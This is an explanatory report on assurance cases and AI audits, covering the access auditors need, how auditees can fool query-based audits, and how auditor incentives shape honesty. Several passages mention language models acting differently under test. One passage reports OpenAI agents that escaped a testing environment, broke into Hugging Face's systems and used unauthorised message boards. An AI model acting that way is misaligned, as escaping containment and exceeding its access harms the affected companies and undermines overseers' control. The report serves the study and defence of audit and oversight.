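UL 4600 gives companies a lot of freedom. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that "safe" in the standard means having an acceptable risk as defined in the safety case, so the company that writes the case also defines "safe". Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* states that an independent assessor must check the case, but the assessor can be an employee and the company doesn't have to publish the case. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, nevertheless encourages companies to use an outside assessor.

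### A small case for the sepsis alarm

Suppose the hospital repairs its slow laboratory feed and runs the alarm in the background for a year before deciding whether to use it again. It first needs a standard for "safe enough". Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing this on the existing system's performance, published standards or the views of people who know the setting well. The hospital's doctors decide that, of every 100 patients who develop sepsis, at least 60 must have a nurse at the bedside within 15 minutes of a timely alert. The top claim is that the alarm will meet this standard on the adult wards over the next year.

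| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** the alarm flags at least 80% of local sepsis patients in time | It flagged 340 of 400 (85%) during the background year | Next year's patients will be similar | A planned cancer ward will bring patients with unusual blood counts |
| **Staff response:** a nurse arrives within 15 minutes of at least 80% of timely alerts | A nurse did so for 90 of 100 such alerts in a ward trial | Nurses respond as quickly at night as by day | Nurses may start to ignore alerts once the trial is over |
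| **Failure handling:** staff notice a fault within ten minutes and go back to checking patients by hand | Staff did so in all 20 drills | Real faults are like the drills | After only 20 drills, the true failure rate could still be 14% |
| **Monitoring:** the hospital notices a serious decline within three months and pauses the alarm | A named doctor reviews results monthly, and the vendor can't install updates without a retest | The doctor learns of missed cases | Three months bring only about 100 sepsis cases, too few to reveal a small decline |

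If the accuracy and staff-response claims are both only just true, nurses will reach 64 of every 100 patients in time (80 per cent of 80). That leaves a margin of four patients for short breakdowns and gradual decline, so the case also needs the claims about failure handling and monitoring. On the measured figures, nurses would reach about 76.

A reviewer then asks when the ward trial took place and learns that all 100 alerts came during the day. About half of the hospital's sepsis alerts come at night, when each nurse looks after twice as many patients. The hospital repeats the trial at night, and a nurse arrives in time for only 40 of 100 alerts. Of every 100 patients with sepsis, the alarm still flags 85, but nurses reach only about 55 in time (38 by day and 17 at night). The top claim is false, even though the model is as accurate as before and the claims about failures and monitoring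 still hold.

The reviewer found this problem because the author had written down the assumption about night shifts. A report stating only "90 of 100 alerts answered" would have hidden that assumption, and more testing of the model wouldn't have exposed the problem. The hospital could send night alerts to a dedicated team and repeat the trial, or it could use the alarm only by day and narrow the top claim to match.

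### A toolkit for outside assessors

Whoever writes an assurance case chooses which claims to make. Kim and colleagues instead fix the topics in advance in their toolkit for third-party assessors. Their responsibility matrix lists six roles, from leaders and developers to end-users and affected communities, against the stages of a system's life. The assessor uses the matrix to decide whom to question about each stage, and an interview protocol supplies the questions.

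The assessor then grades about 40 topics on a maturity scale with four levels: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. Each topic gets one grade for the process the team followed and another for the outcome. For example, a team is lagging on responding to harm if it hasn't considered what to do when the model hurts someone. To be industry-leading on outcomes, it needs automated real-time monitoring, a tested way to return to an earlier version, and logs of incidents and decisions.

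The report template uses fixed rules to turn the grades into one of four overall ratings. A single lagging grade means the whole system falls short of baseline expectations, and a single topic that the assessor can't examine produces the rating "inadequate access", so a good average can't hide a serious gap. But a team that kept no records of one stage gets the same rating as a team with no plan for switching off a harmful model.

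Kim and colleagues tried the toolkit on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already retired when they interviewed four employees about it. They found that leaders had pushed for the project because they wanted to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The team hadn't adequately consulted the intended users, and the tool's designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The second system was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people about it, including three end-users. One end-user wanted to know how the model affected people later on but had no way to find out. Some knowledge had also been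 lost as three successive teams worked on the tool.

The researchers also gave a ten-minute presentation to six experts from finance, the car industry and a non-profit, and asked for their opinions. Most thought the toolkit was sound and that experienced assessors could learn it easily. One found it too high-level, and another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a car company couldn't imagine any past employer agreeing to a third-party assessment.

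These trials show that trained researchers can use the toolkit to find plausible problems, but not how many problems it misses, whether two assessors would give the same grades, or whether a system improves afterwards. Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance records or documentation from either system, so they didn't properly test the half of the scale that grades outcomes. They had also used the document tool to help design the scale, so its success there is weaker evidence. They interviewed nobody who needed housing and recruited the experts through their own contacts and referrals. A university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, helped fund the work. The researchers call their evidence exploratory.

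### Arguing towards the desired conclusion

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers" (quoted in *Normalisation of deviance*, London Review of Books). The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The inquiry concluded that the military's use of safety cases had encouraged "paper safety" at the expense of real safety, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

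The engineer Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases as a method, in papers such as *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Leveson's objection as confirmation bias, meaning that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) considers it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an exchange on an engineering mailing list, Andrew Rae relayed Leveson's worry that regulators who read a safety case adopt its authors' way of thinking. Peter Ladkin, who like Rae offered no data in the exchange, replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't then suffer from the same bias "in spades".

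Defenders of safety cases can answer that a reviewer from outside the team should try to find flaws in the argument. The rules on who may audit should determine how independent that reviewer must be, but the reviewer also needs enough time and knowledge. Some cases run to hundreds of pages, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns that reviewers who have to search for the argument may end up checking mainly how it is presented.

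Authors can also look for doubts about their own argument and record them as defeaters. If the Nimrod safety case had been required to list the ways fuel could reach a hot pipe, it would have needed evidence to dismiss each one. People convinced that the aircraft was safe might still have accepted weak evidence, so a duty to list doubts works best when someone else can add to the list.

A third safeguard is to decide beforehand what result would lead to rejection. The hospital's doctors set their minimum of 60 patients before seeing any trial results, so nobody could later call 55 close enough without openly changing the standard. Kim and colleagues' rating rules do something similar. An organisation can still choose a lenient standard, but outsiders can at least see what it chose.

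### Whether assurance cases improve decisions

No study covered here has measured whether an assurance case helps people make better decisions about a system. Habli and colleagues looked for research on whether safety cases are worth the effort compared with other safety work, and found very little beyond interviews, literature reviews and accounts of individual projects. Their judgment that the evidence is weak is somewhat more credible because they work at York, where much of the method originated, and two of them helped to write AMLAS. They also warn that a useless safety case can do harm by taking money from other safety work.

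The collider study by Viger and colleagues comes closest to measuring how many of the relevant doubts a team can find. Four people spent a combined 92 working days over about three months building a case with 506 elements, 105 of them defeaters. CERN's experts confirmed that ten of these defeaters were real concerns that the public documents hadn't covered in detail. The experts' own review revealed only six relevant doubts that the team had missed or misjudged, so the team had found 102 of 108, or 94 per cent. That percentage leaves out any danger that neither group thought of.

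The study shows that writing an assurance case can expose gaps in documents, at a small cost compared with the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system. It doesn't show that CERN was unaware of the ten concerns or that anyone made the collider safer as a result. Viger and colleagues didn't compare their method with any other, and three of the four people who built the case worked for a company that specialises in assurance cases.

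Habli and colleagues suggest that the benefit may depend on how unfamiliar the system is. A more rigorous argument might add little for conventional aircraft brakes but prevent accidents in an aircraft that taxis itself. If so, safety cases should help most with machine learning, but nobody has yet tested this hypothesis. A full trial would be expensive, because an organisation would have to assure the same system in two ways and then follow it for years. A smaller experiment could give hospital committees the same evidence about an alarm with a serious hidden flaw, and give only half of them an assurance case. The researchers could then count how many committees in each group noticed the flaw and refused to approve the alarm.

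## What auditors need to see

A reviewer exposed the flaw in the sepsis alarm's assurance case by asking when the ward trial took place. The hospital had the answer in its records. The organisation under audit usually controls the records an auditor needs, so what an audit can establish depends heavily on what the organisation lets the auditor see.

### From public information to staff interviews

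Auditors usually describe their access to a system in terms taken from software testing. With black-box access, they can send the system inputs and observe its outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect its code, parameters and internal workings. Grey-box access falls in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about the system's development and use, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

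Each kind of information answers different questions about the two invented examples:

| What the auditor sees | Fraud model | Sepsis alarm | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | Which data the agency says it uses | How well the vendor says the alarm performs, and by what measure | Whether the statements are true |
| Answers to queries | Whether changing only the postcode triggers a hold | What share of stored sepsis cases the alarm flags | Failures that nobody thought to test for |
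| Answers with scores | Whether the postcode raises the score without triggering a hold | How many extra alerts a lower threshold would produce | Why the score changed |
| Internal parameters | Which inputs affect the score most | Whether the alarm reacts to how often staff order blood tests | Whether the training labels were right |
| Training data and documentation | Whether "fraud" meant a confirmed finding or a suspicion | Whether the training patients resembled the hospital's own | How the system performs now |
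| Deployment logs | How long honest claimants waited | When each alert went off and when a nurse arrived | Why staff acted as they did |
| Staff interviews | Whether investigators feel free to release a high-scoring claim | Why nurses silenced the alerts | How often it happens |

Suppose the agency holds claims that score above 0.70, and changing a claimant's postcode raises the score from 0.40 to 0.65. An auditor who sees only "hold" or "clear" gets "clear" both times and concludes that the postcode makes no difference. With the scores, the auditor would know that the same change could cause a slightly more suspicious claim to be held.

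Deeper access to the model doesn't replace the logs and interviews in the last two rows of the table. An auditor who had every parameter of the sepsis model but no logs or interviews would have missed the late laboratory results and the silenced alerts. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, because auditors mainly need access to people. But people misremember and protect their colleagues, so an auditor should check what they say against the logs.

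Auditors of benefits systems have often had very little information to work with. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud model for childcare benefits using only tables that counted the model's past decisions by group. Those tables still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net couldn't query the fraud model of France's family allowance fund and had no labelled records, so it built a replica and tested it on invented claimants.

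### How much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor who can only query it has to guess which ones matter. An auditor with access to the parameters can calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest towards an error, and repeat the step until the system fails. An auditor who can retrain a copy of a language model can find out whether it still contains dangerous information that its developer trained it not to output. Training data and internal test results help auditors trace a fault to its cause.

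White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, if a chatbot doesn't tailor its answers to users' politics, an auditor who can only query it can do no more than collect examples of untailored answers. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell conservative from liberal users by looking at the model's internal state. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect. Some of these researchers also worked for organisations that evaluate AI models and stand to gain from wider access.

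*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and argues that it works on any kind of model, carries less risk of leaks and tests how the system really behaves. Google went further in 2021, when it told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

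Recent experiments support each side on different questions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, how much of the audited model it could see and how many queries it could make.

In the first task, the networks estimated the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. For all but the smallest networks, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3. In the second task, the networks had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Networks given only the predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Access to the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and access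 to its internal layers raised it by roughly another 0.11.

The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer (AUC 0.92) slightly outperformed one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals (0.90). But detectors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, and deeper access made them worse on some kinds.

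This evidence suggests that an auditor should ask for more claims before asking for parameters when checking whether the fraud model holds one group's claims more often, but needs the model's internals if they suspect the agency is faking its answers. The exact figures won't carry over, because the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each.

Small samples can mislead auditors about which group a model disadvantages. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending and slightly disadvantages Black people. More than a tenth of the estimates based on 1,000 people, and a quarter of those based on 500, wrongly indicated that the model disadvantaged White people. An auditee can therefore appear cooperative while providing too little data for a reliable audit.

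### How an auditee can mislead an auditor

An auditee can choose which evidence the auditor sees. The sepsis alarm's vendor, for example, might supply records only from hospitals where the alarm did well. An auditee can also present a different version from the one in use, such as this year's release when most hospitals still run last year's. The system or the people who run it can also behave differently once they recognise a test, as language models sometimes do.

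A reported case from 2025 involves Meta's public library of advertisements, which regulators can search for scams. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation which found that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used, ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. This was cheaper than checking all advertisers.

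An auditor can end up with the wrong answer even if nobody intends to deceive them. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of a developer that loosens a filter or connects a new tool after the test. The model is the same, but the system may no longer behave as the auditor reported.

### What an audit by queries can guard against

It takes surprisingly few false answers to hide an unfair gap. Suppose that the rules allow a gap of at most 5 percentage points between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, that the true gap in the auditor's sample is 6 points, and that the auditor queries 200 people from each group. Changing one answer changes that group's rate by 1/200, or half a point. The provider therefore needs to falsify only two of the 400 answers to pass. Godinot and colleagues prove the general rule:

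m ≥ (d − ε) × n_min, rounded up to a whole number

Here m is the number of false answers the provider needs, d is the true gap in the sample, ε is the largest gap allowed and n_min is the size of the smaller group in the sample. If the smaller group had only 40 people, one false answer would be enough.

The auditor can include check queries whose true answers they already know, perhaps from decisions the agency has sent to real claimants. If the provider can't recognise these and answers m of the n queries falsely, the chance that k checks among them catch at least one false answer is about 1 − (1 − m/n)^k. With 400 queries, two false answers and 50 checks, that chance is only 22 per cent.

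Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the cases an auditor checks within a longer list. The provider and auditor agree on the list, and the provider answers every case and commits to its answers with a cryptographic digest so that it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves a random selection of the answers using private information retrieval, which hides the selection from the provider. To cheat, the provider would therefore have to falsify answers across the whole list.

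They calculated the effect for several data sets, including COMPAS, a set of US records on reoffending. To hide half of the model's racial gap, a provider would falsify 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 under the new protocol. With 50 checks, the auditor's chance of catching the provider would rise from 68 to 90 per cent. This comparison overstates the protocol's benefit, because 156 false answers would remove the gap completely. A provider that aimed exactly at the permitted limit would need about 78, the same proportion as in the ordinary audit, and the auditor's chance of catching it would still be 68 per cent. But the random selection would then show a gap above the limit about half the time, so the provider would still run a large risk of failing.

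The method is also fast. After the initial set-up, each retrieval took about a millisecond from the smallest list of answers and under four seconds from the largest, which filled 8 gigabytes. But the method offers little protection when one group is very small. On a set of social media posts where the smaller language group made up 8 per cent, 50 checks would catch the provider less than 3 per cent of the time.

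An auditor can also look for answers that no plausible model would give. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) takes this approach. A sepsis score, for instance, should usually rise as blood pressure collapses, so a run of answers in which it doesn't would be suspicious. Godinot and colleagues note that the method works only if the auditee doesn't know what the auditor expects.

None of these methods stops a company from switching models after the audit. Godinot (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries beats picking them at random. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness such a company could add later while repeating its old answers on every case the auditor had seen.

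Their formula gives alarming results for the benefits agency. Suppose the agency has 5,000 claims from each of two groups, and its model clears 90 per cent of both. To create the widest possible gap in clearance rates, it would clear the 500 held claims in one group and hold the 4,500 cleared claims in the other, changing 5,000 decisions in all. If the auditor has already seen 1,000 of those, the agency can still change the other 4,000 and open a gap of 80 percentage points. If the auditor has seen 4,000, the agency can still open a gap of 20 points. Verma and colleagues found smaller gaps when they limited the company to ordinary types of model. Changing so many decisions would also be obvious in the deployment logs, so auditors have good reason to keep checking them after launch.

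### The four AI Assurance Levels

Frontier developers have the most complicated systems to audit and the most to hide. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* rank audits of these companies by how much confidence a reader can place in the result. The forecasts and rough cost estimates date from January 2026:

| Level | Time | Main access | Resistance to deception | Feasible | Cost |
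|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with scores; some internal documents | Low; auditors mostly trust what the company tells them | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety cases, interviews | Can expose carelessness and favourably chosen tests | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Internals of all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Can expose most concealment | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
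| AAL-4 | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Designed to expose determined, well-funded deception | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The last two dates assumed that companies and governments would soon start investing heavily. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors also start to verify that the model they are testing is the one in use.

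Real access can be hard to place on this scale, as an investigation in 2026 shows. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped a testing environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' actions. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. Redwood Research, which supplied one of the three, says that the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May was out of scope.

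But the researchers did see the agents' private reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that they spent roughly $400,000 on using AI to read them. The researchers also stated, as reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their access to logs was deeper than the first level requires but their visit was shorter, and a single number for the level would not have shown both differences.

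The third level resembles a September 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for outside evaluators to work inside frontier companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to do this work itself, but its point about timing is sound. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

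Critics of embedding raise objections that also apply to the higher levels. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding was a recipe for "cultural capture", because auditors who share an office with staff may adopt their outlook. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact proprietary or security-sensitive details, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Edwards still expects commercial and political interests to shape the redactions.

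Companies may also deliver less access than they promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge, and in November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Readers need to know the terms to make that comparison. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to disclose what access they had.

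### The case for secrecy

Auditees have legitimate reasons to withhold information. A developer may have spent years and a lot of money on a model that a competitor could copy in minutes from a leaked file. Goyal and colleagues point out that even query access can let outsiders imitate a model or extract some of its training data. Anyone who stole a frontier model's parameters could run it without its safeguards.

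The benefits agency's files contain details of claimants' health, debts and families, and the hospital's records are at least as private. The agency also has good reason not to publish the fraud model's parameters, because a fraudster who knew which details raise the score could avoid them.

Most of these reasons weigh more against publishing the material than against showing it to a few auditors who have agreed to keep it secret. Casper and colleagues observe that AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another, so departing employees may take more secrets with them than auditors do. But every extra person with access adds some risk, and an auditor who works for several competing developers could unintentionally pass ideas between them.

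### Giving access without leaks

The oldest solution is a secure room, where auditors work at the company's premises on its equipment and take away only their conclusions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors, examines nuclear facilities on site. The main drawback is the time and travel it requires of auditors.

A controlled interface lets the auditor work remotely. The auditor sends test programs, and the company runs them on the model and returns only the results. In one version, the auditor first develops the tests on a mock model with mock data. Casper and colleagues warn that some harmless-looking results would let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters, so the two sides need someone to settle disputes over individual requests. The company could also learn what the tests are and prepare for them.

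A secure enclave, a part of a chip that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner, can protect both the auditor and the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

For personal data, the auditee can add random noise to tables of totals so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in them. Zaccour and colleagues found that, even with strong privacy protection, tables based on more than 5,000 people gave reliable estimates of the gap between groups. But removing a single important field from individual records could mislead an auditor who ran those records through the model. A benefits agency might therefore protect claimants better, and mislead auditors less, by releasing noisy totals than by releasing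 records with fields removed.

Confidentiality terms cover anything the auditor still has to see. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members can read the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would give an advantage. Contracts can impose penalties for leaks, and professional bodies can sanction members. The terms should also say what the auditor may publish. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can.

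Cryptography can help show that the deployed model is the one that was tested. The auditor computes a digital fingerprint of the tested file, and anyone who can inspect the hospital's server can check that the alarm's file has the same fingerprint. Where no outsider can inspect the server, secure hardware can sign a statement of what it is running, although users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's parameters. However, Godinot and colleagues warn that such proofs may need a lot of computing power.

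A fingerprint covers only what goes into it. If it leaves out the alert threshold, a hospital could change the threshold without changing the fingerprint.

### When the deployer doesn't own the model

Many organisations buy their AI from someone else, so no single party can give an auditor everything. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that deploys another firm's model usually has the logs, the instructions given to the model and the documents the model retrieves, but not the parameters or training data. The paper calls this "grey-box" access, whereas Casper and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the model's internals. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw.

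An auditor who works for the hospital can measure how quickly nurses respond to the sepsis alarm but can't see whether the vendor trained the model on patients like the hospital's. One who works for the vendor can examine the training data but may never visit a ward. If the vendor also uses another company's language model to read nurses' notes, both auditors may be unaware that this company has updated it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) likewise concludes that no single actor can see all of a complex system's behaviour and risks.

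The benefits agency has an easier task because it built its own model. A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs. At that point, the hospital could require the vendor to give its auditor access to the training records and past test results, notify it of every update, and let it keep the old version until it has tested the new one. A small hospital may be unable to get these terms from a large vendor, but several hospitals could negotiate together, or they could share one audit of the model and then each test the alarm on their own wards.

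If the vendor refuses, the hospital can still send it test cases and check the answers, as US federal agencies could under the 2024 memorandum. The hospital should include some cases whose outcomes only it knows, because otherwise the vendor could adjust the answers and would have a reason to.

In its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, the UK government listed limited access to information among the obstacles that assurance firms face. It planned to bring together a consortium whose tasks would include working out what information those firms need. A hospital could write an agreed list into its contract with a vendor, but if the list were voluntary, the vendor wouldn't have to accept it.

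## Who may audit, and who pays them

An auditor with full access to the fraud model can still understate its faults. If the benefits agency chooses and pays the audit firm, the firm has to consider that an honest report might lead the agency to hire someone else next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) say in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that this arrangement is normal in financial accounting and common in fields such as food safety and timber. They also ran a large field experiment to test the effects of changing it.

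### How a fee can bias an audit

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $20,000 a year from the agency and expects to keep it as a client for five more years. A report that the model treats one group unfairly could cost the firm $100,000. A false pass that was discovered would cost it $1 million in fines and lost clients. A firm that cared only about money would expect to gain from a false pass whenever the chance of discovery was below 10 per cent.

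Consulting work makes the conflict of interest worse. If the firm also earns $50,000 a year by advising the agency on its computer systems, it could lose $350,000 by reporting the fault, and a false pass is profitable at any chance of exposure up to 35 per cent. If its consultants helped to set up the model's controls, the firm would also be judging its own work. Individual auditors may hope for a job at the agency, and a contract might promise a bonus for a pass. An agency that only wants a certificate will also prefer the cheapest firm, and firms can lower their prices most easily by skipping the tests.

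Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately. Duflo and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial even if they want to. An auditor can also favour the client without writing anything false, for example by accepting a convenient sample or describing a serious fault as an area for improvement.

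### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, a US energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships outside its main accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts every year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the company. Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March 2001 Andersen took him off the Enron work after Enron complained about him.

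Andersen collapsed in 2002. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported California's new audit laws, cites this in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* as an example of how much an auditor's reputation is worth. But the risk of collapse didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. Fear of losing its reputation deters an auditor only if exposure is likely, and the partners whose income depended on Enron's fees had more to gain from keeping Enron as a client than the rest of the firm did.

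In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US Congress created a non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also limited the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US securities regulator asked Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but it declined. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

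### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

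Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, starting in 2009. They took all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two regions and randomly chose 233 for the new system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
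3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, known as back-checks, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

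The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare audit reports with actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the engineers found that only 41 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of the plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where the engineers found only 19 per cent. A reading in that range shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

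The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 in every 100 readings. But 39 per cent of reported particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers' readings.

Among firms that worked under both systems at once, the share of readings reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at the plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms. Higher profits alone don't explain it either, because the average fee rose by only 21,000 rupees, while doing the job properly cost about 26,000 rupees more for an auditor who had previously taken no measurements.

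About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the others. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

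The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts and many of them remained above the limit. They had good reason to make those cuts, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the electricity or water of about one plant in ten.

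Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay itself had an effect. But all the auditors in the new system started receiving it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' behaviour depends on who chooses them, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work. The firms in Gujarat that changed their reports already had the necessary skills and certificates. There is no obvious reason auditors of AI systems would respond differently to the same pressures.

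Back-checks are harder to apply to AI audits. The engineers in Gujarat used the same instruments as the auditors, at the same places, and compared the results with a legal limit. Parts of an AI audit can be checked in a similar way. If an auditor reviews 500 held benefit claims to see how many were justified, another team could review a random 100 of them without seeing the auditor's answers. But if the auditor concludes that the agency's human oversight is "adequate", a second auditor could honestly disagree. Paying auditors based on agreement would then encourage them to guess what the second auditor will write.

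An AI system can also change between the audit and the check, so the auditee would have to keep a copy of the audited version. Random assignment also needs many auditors who can do the same work. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could measure waste water. Far fewer organisations could examine a frontier developer's models, and some of them may already work for a competitor.

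The effect on emissions also depended on a regulator that punished bad results. If nobody can make the benefits agency fix an unfair model, a more honest audit may not help claimants much.

### Comparing the remedies

Forced rotation would have ended Andersen's long relationship with Enron, and a new firm might have asked harder questions. But false reports were routine in Gujarat despite a three-year limit on auditors' terms, because a plant that lost one lenient auditor could hire another. Rotation also loses what the previous auditor learned. A new auditor of the sepsis alarm would have to learn how the laboratory feed works and which wards silence their alerts.

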